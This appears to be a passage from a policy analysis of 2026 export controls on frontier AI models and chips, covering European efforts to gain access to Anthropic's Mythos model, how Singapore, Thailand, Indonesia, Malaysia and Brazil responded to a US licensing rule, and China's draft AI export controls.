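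President Emmanuel Macron led the talks on how to use trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planned to press for European access. He argued that access was needed for defence, since Anthropic's Mythos model can find software flaws, and a power company without it may repair its systems more slowly than attackers with a similar tool can exploit them. No European bank had the model at the time, and the European Union wanted access to study its effects.

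Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that European access was in America's interest too. She pointed out that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so an attack on a bank in Frankfurt could also cause losses in New York. The argument works for banks and payment networks but is weaker for a European software company that competes with American ones.

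Britain had a different problem. The order had cut off its AI Security Institute, and a list of companies might have left out a government body. Granting trusted status to all of Britain would have restored the institute's access, but also that of every other user there. An exemption for named organisations of any kind would have let the institute back in without including everyone else.

The summit ended on 17 June without a trusted-partner scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. techpartner.news described the trusted-partner idea as still under discussion.

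Nine days later, Lutnick's partner list for Mythos 5 listed individual organisations but left out the allies who had asked for access. The licence requirement ended on 30 June, which removed the most urgent reason for a scheme, and the talks don't appear to have produced a public agreement.

Al Majalla argues that such a scheme would divide the West into ranks, with some allies getting broad access and others little or none. These ranks would be more obvious in a list of countries than in a list of companies, but Portugal's government would still notice if a company list included 40 British companies and no Portuguese ones.

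### Five governments respond to the November 2026 rule

In its press release on the November rule, BIS said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It added that the United States was committed to spreading American technology for legitimate commercial use. The release did not mention the five countries that the rule singled out, but the local press did. For example, the headline *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (Lucas, 2026) identified Brazil as the only Latin American country on the list.

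Singapore responded by defending its reputation. A government spokesperson quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) said that Singapore did not condone companies that used their association with it to break other countries' laws. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said she would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. By 18 November, Singapore and the US had agreed to follow up on arrangements for that access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

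Singapore's official tone was polite, but its home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). If that is right, BIS penalised Singapore for diversion while other American agencies were slow to help it catch the people responsible.

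Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule, did not want to become a hub for sending American chips to China, and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found empty server racks.

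Malaysia had more to lose because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) says that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expected American curbs to reduce demand for AI computing across the region, especially in Malaysia. The current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless said that data centres should comply. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia planned to brief all 117 approved data-centre projects.

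By 1 December Johari was telling parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rule because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked Washington for a list of importers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The permit Malaysia introduced in 2025 covers chips leaving the country, which may explain why its officials know so little about those arriving. BIS can probably learn many of the names from licence applications and suppliers' reports, and could help by sharing them.

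Anwar set a limit on cooperation the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept an American condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States. He would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila.

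The condition Anwar described differs from the BIS rule, which requires licences for chips going to Malaysia. His answer still shows how a government may judge a rule based on where companies are headquartered. He accepted that Washington could give orders to American companies, and said it would be up to Chinese companies if Beijing did the same. But he objected to Washington deciding which other countries' companies could operate in Malaysia.

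In Brazil, President Lula's government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule could affect the government's own plans, and Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, mentions a federal supercomputer and private data centres that the government has been encouraging. He also stresses that BIS introduced a licence requirement, not an embargo, though the distinction matters less to a buyer who can't predict how long a licence will take.

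In the newspaper column *Data center no Brasil*, Souza argues that the rule affects computing power that Brazil hopes to sell abroad. His example is a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance's headquarters would have counted against it under the older rules too, but only the new rule requires a Brazilian university to get a licence for its chips, because BIS considers Brazil a diversion risk.

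None of the five governments publicly refused to cooperate. All of them have reasons to keep good relations with Washington, and BIS had threatened further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Their restraint is therefore poor evidence that they considered the rule fair.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed restricting its AI exports according to what a technology can do. The published accounts mention no tiers of countries. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists chip design.

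The draft would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites, apps or online software services. A Malaysian bank could therefore keep sending requests to a powerful Chinese model, but the developer might need a licence to install that model on the bank's own servers. The controls would not cover technology that developers have already published, and exports of open-source technology would get simpler licensing.

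The Chinese draft resembles the American framework's control on model weights, which also used a measure of capability and did not restrict remote use. BIS, however, combined its control with a ranking of countries. Unlike the Chinese draft, the June order on Anthropic's models restricted remote use by foreigners.

A capability rule lets China present its controls as a response to dangerous technology. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. Foreign customers of DeepSeek or Alibaba also have less reason to feel China has singled them out. But licensing officials can still favour some countries over others, and their refusals may not become public.

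The draft also affects Harithas's argument. China can attract middle-tier countries with open models only if its companies keep releasing good ones. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If they did, a government that had chosen Chinese models to escape dependence on Washington would find itself dependent on Beijing.

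### Are entity rules read as less hostile?

The Megaspeed case suggests that third countries find action against a company easier to accept than action against them. Indonesia raided the firm's office, Singapore and Malaysia opened investigations, and Malaysia asked its data centres not to deal with the listed companies. None of these governments appears to have defended the firm in public. When BIS named the countries, however, Singapore defended its reputation and Anwar said what he would not accept.

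Megaspeed was easy to disown, however, because it was only a few years old and already under investigation in Singapore when BIS listed it. The response might have been very different if BIS had listed a large Singaporean bank or a Malaysian state company. The two decisions also came a week apart, so it is hard to tell which one officials were reacting to.

China has much less reason to see entity rules as a milder option, since many of the restricted firms are leading Chinese companies. China and the United States have both brought company lists into trade talks, as with the suspended Affiliates Rule. Even so, in September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

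Judging individual companies can also be more intrusive than ranking countries. To learn how a company behaves, an official may need to see its customer list and operating records and visit its server rooms. The Fudan paper warns that such checks would turn data centres in Europe and South-East Asia into American "enclaves". It discusses a draft that never took effect, and a Chinese university may be inclined to read American policy critically. But a government that cares about its sovereignty could well prefer a cap on chip imports to regular visits by foreign inspectors.

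How a government interprets an entity decision probably depends a good deal on whether it has seen the evidence. Johari said in November that Malaysia had received no proof that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally, and asked for the shipping documents. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. BIS doesn't need such proof to list a company, and it may have to protect its sources. If BIS shares no evidence, the host government has to choose between accepting the US claim and defending a company it knows little about.
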